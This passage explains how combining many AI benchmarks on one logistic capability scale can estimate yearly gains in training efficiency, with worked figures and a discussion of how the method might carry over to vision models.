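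A direct test in vision would record accuracy each year at several fixed training budgets, using the same images every time. If accuracy kept improving at the smallest budget, the alternative formula would underestimate progress without more compute. If accuracy improved only at the largest budget, a constant multiplier would be the wrong way to forecast accuracy.

### Combining many benchmarks

Another approach avoids relying on a single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

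score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

As before, σ is the logistic function. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty and 73% when its capability is one unit higher. Two models that have no benchmark in common can be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. This could help in vision, where AlexNet-era networks have ImageNet scores but few results on newer benchmarks.

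The efficiency estimate compares the gain from better methods with the gain from more compute. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, capability rises by about 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Across the most capable models, better methods raise capability by about 0.297 a year at equal compute. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as raising the logarithm of compute by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77, or using roughly six times the compute.

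The range is wide, at 1- to 50-fold a year, mainly because the first step depends on just three families of Meta's Llama language models. Two of them imply gains of four- to fivefold a year, and the third implies about 20-fold. Using more benchmarks reduced the dependence on any one test, but the uncertainty is no smaller than for ImageNet. The method also assumes the gain is the same at every scale, because there were too few data to test this.

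A vision version would need models with scores on several overlapping benchmarks, reliable figures for their training compute, and families of models trained at different sizes with the same data and methods. Public models such as the CLIP models trained on DataComp could supply those families, but many leading backbones were trained on private datasets. Researchers would also have to treat fine-tuned, frozen and zero-shot scores as different tests.

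Assuming a single capability is also a problem. Even among the 38 benchmarks, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on a test that uses images, while several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. Vision backbones differ at least as much, since CLIP's frozen features are good for classification but poor for detection. A vision index would need at least two scales, one for recognising objects and one for locating them, and efficiency could improve at a different rate on each.
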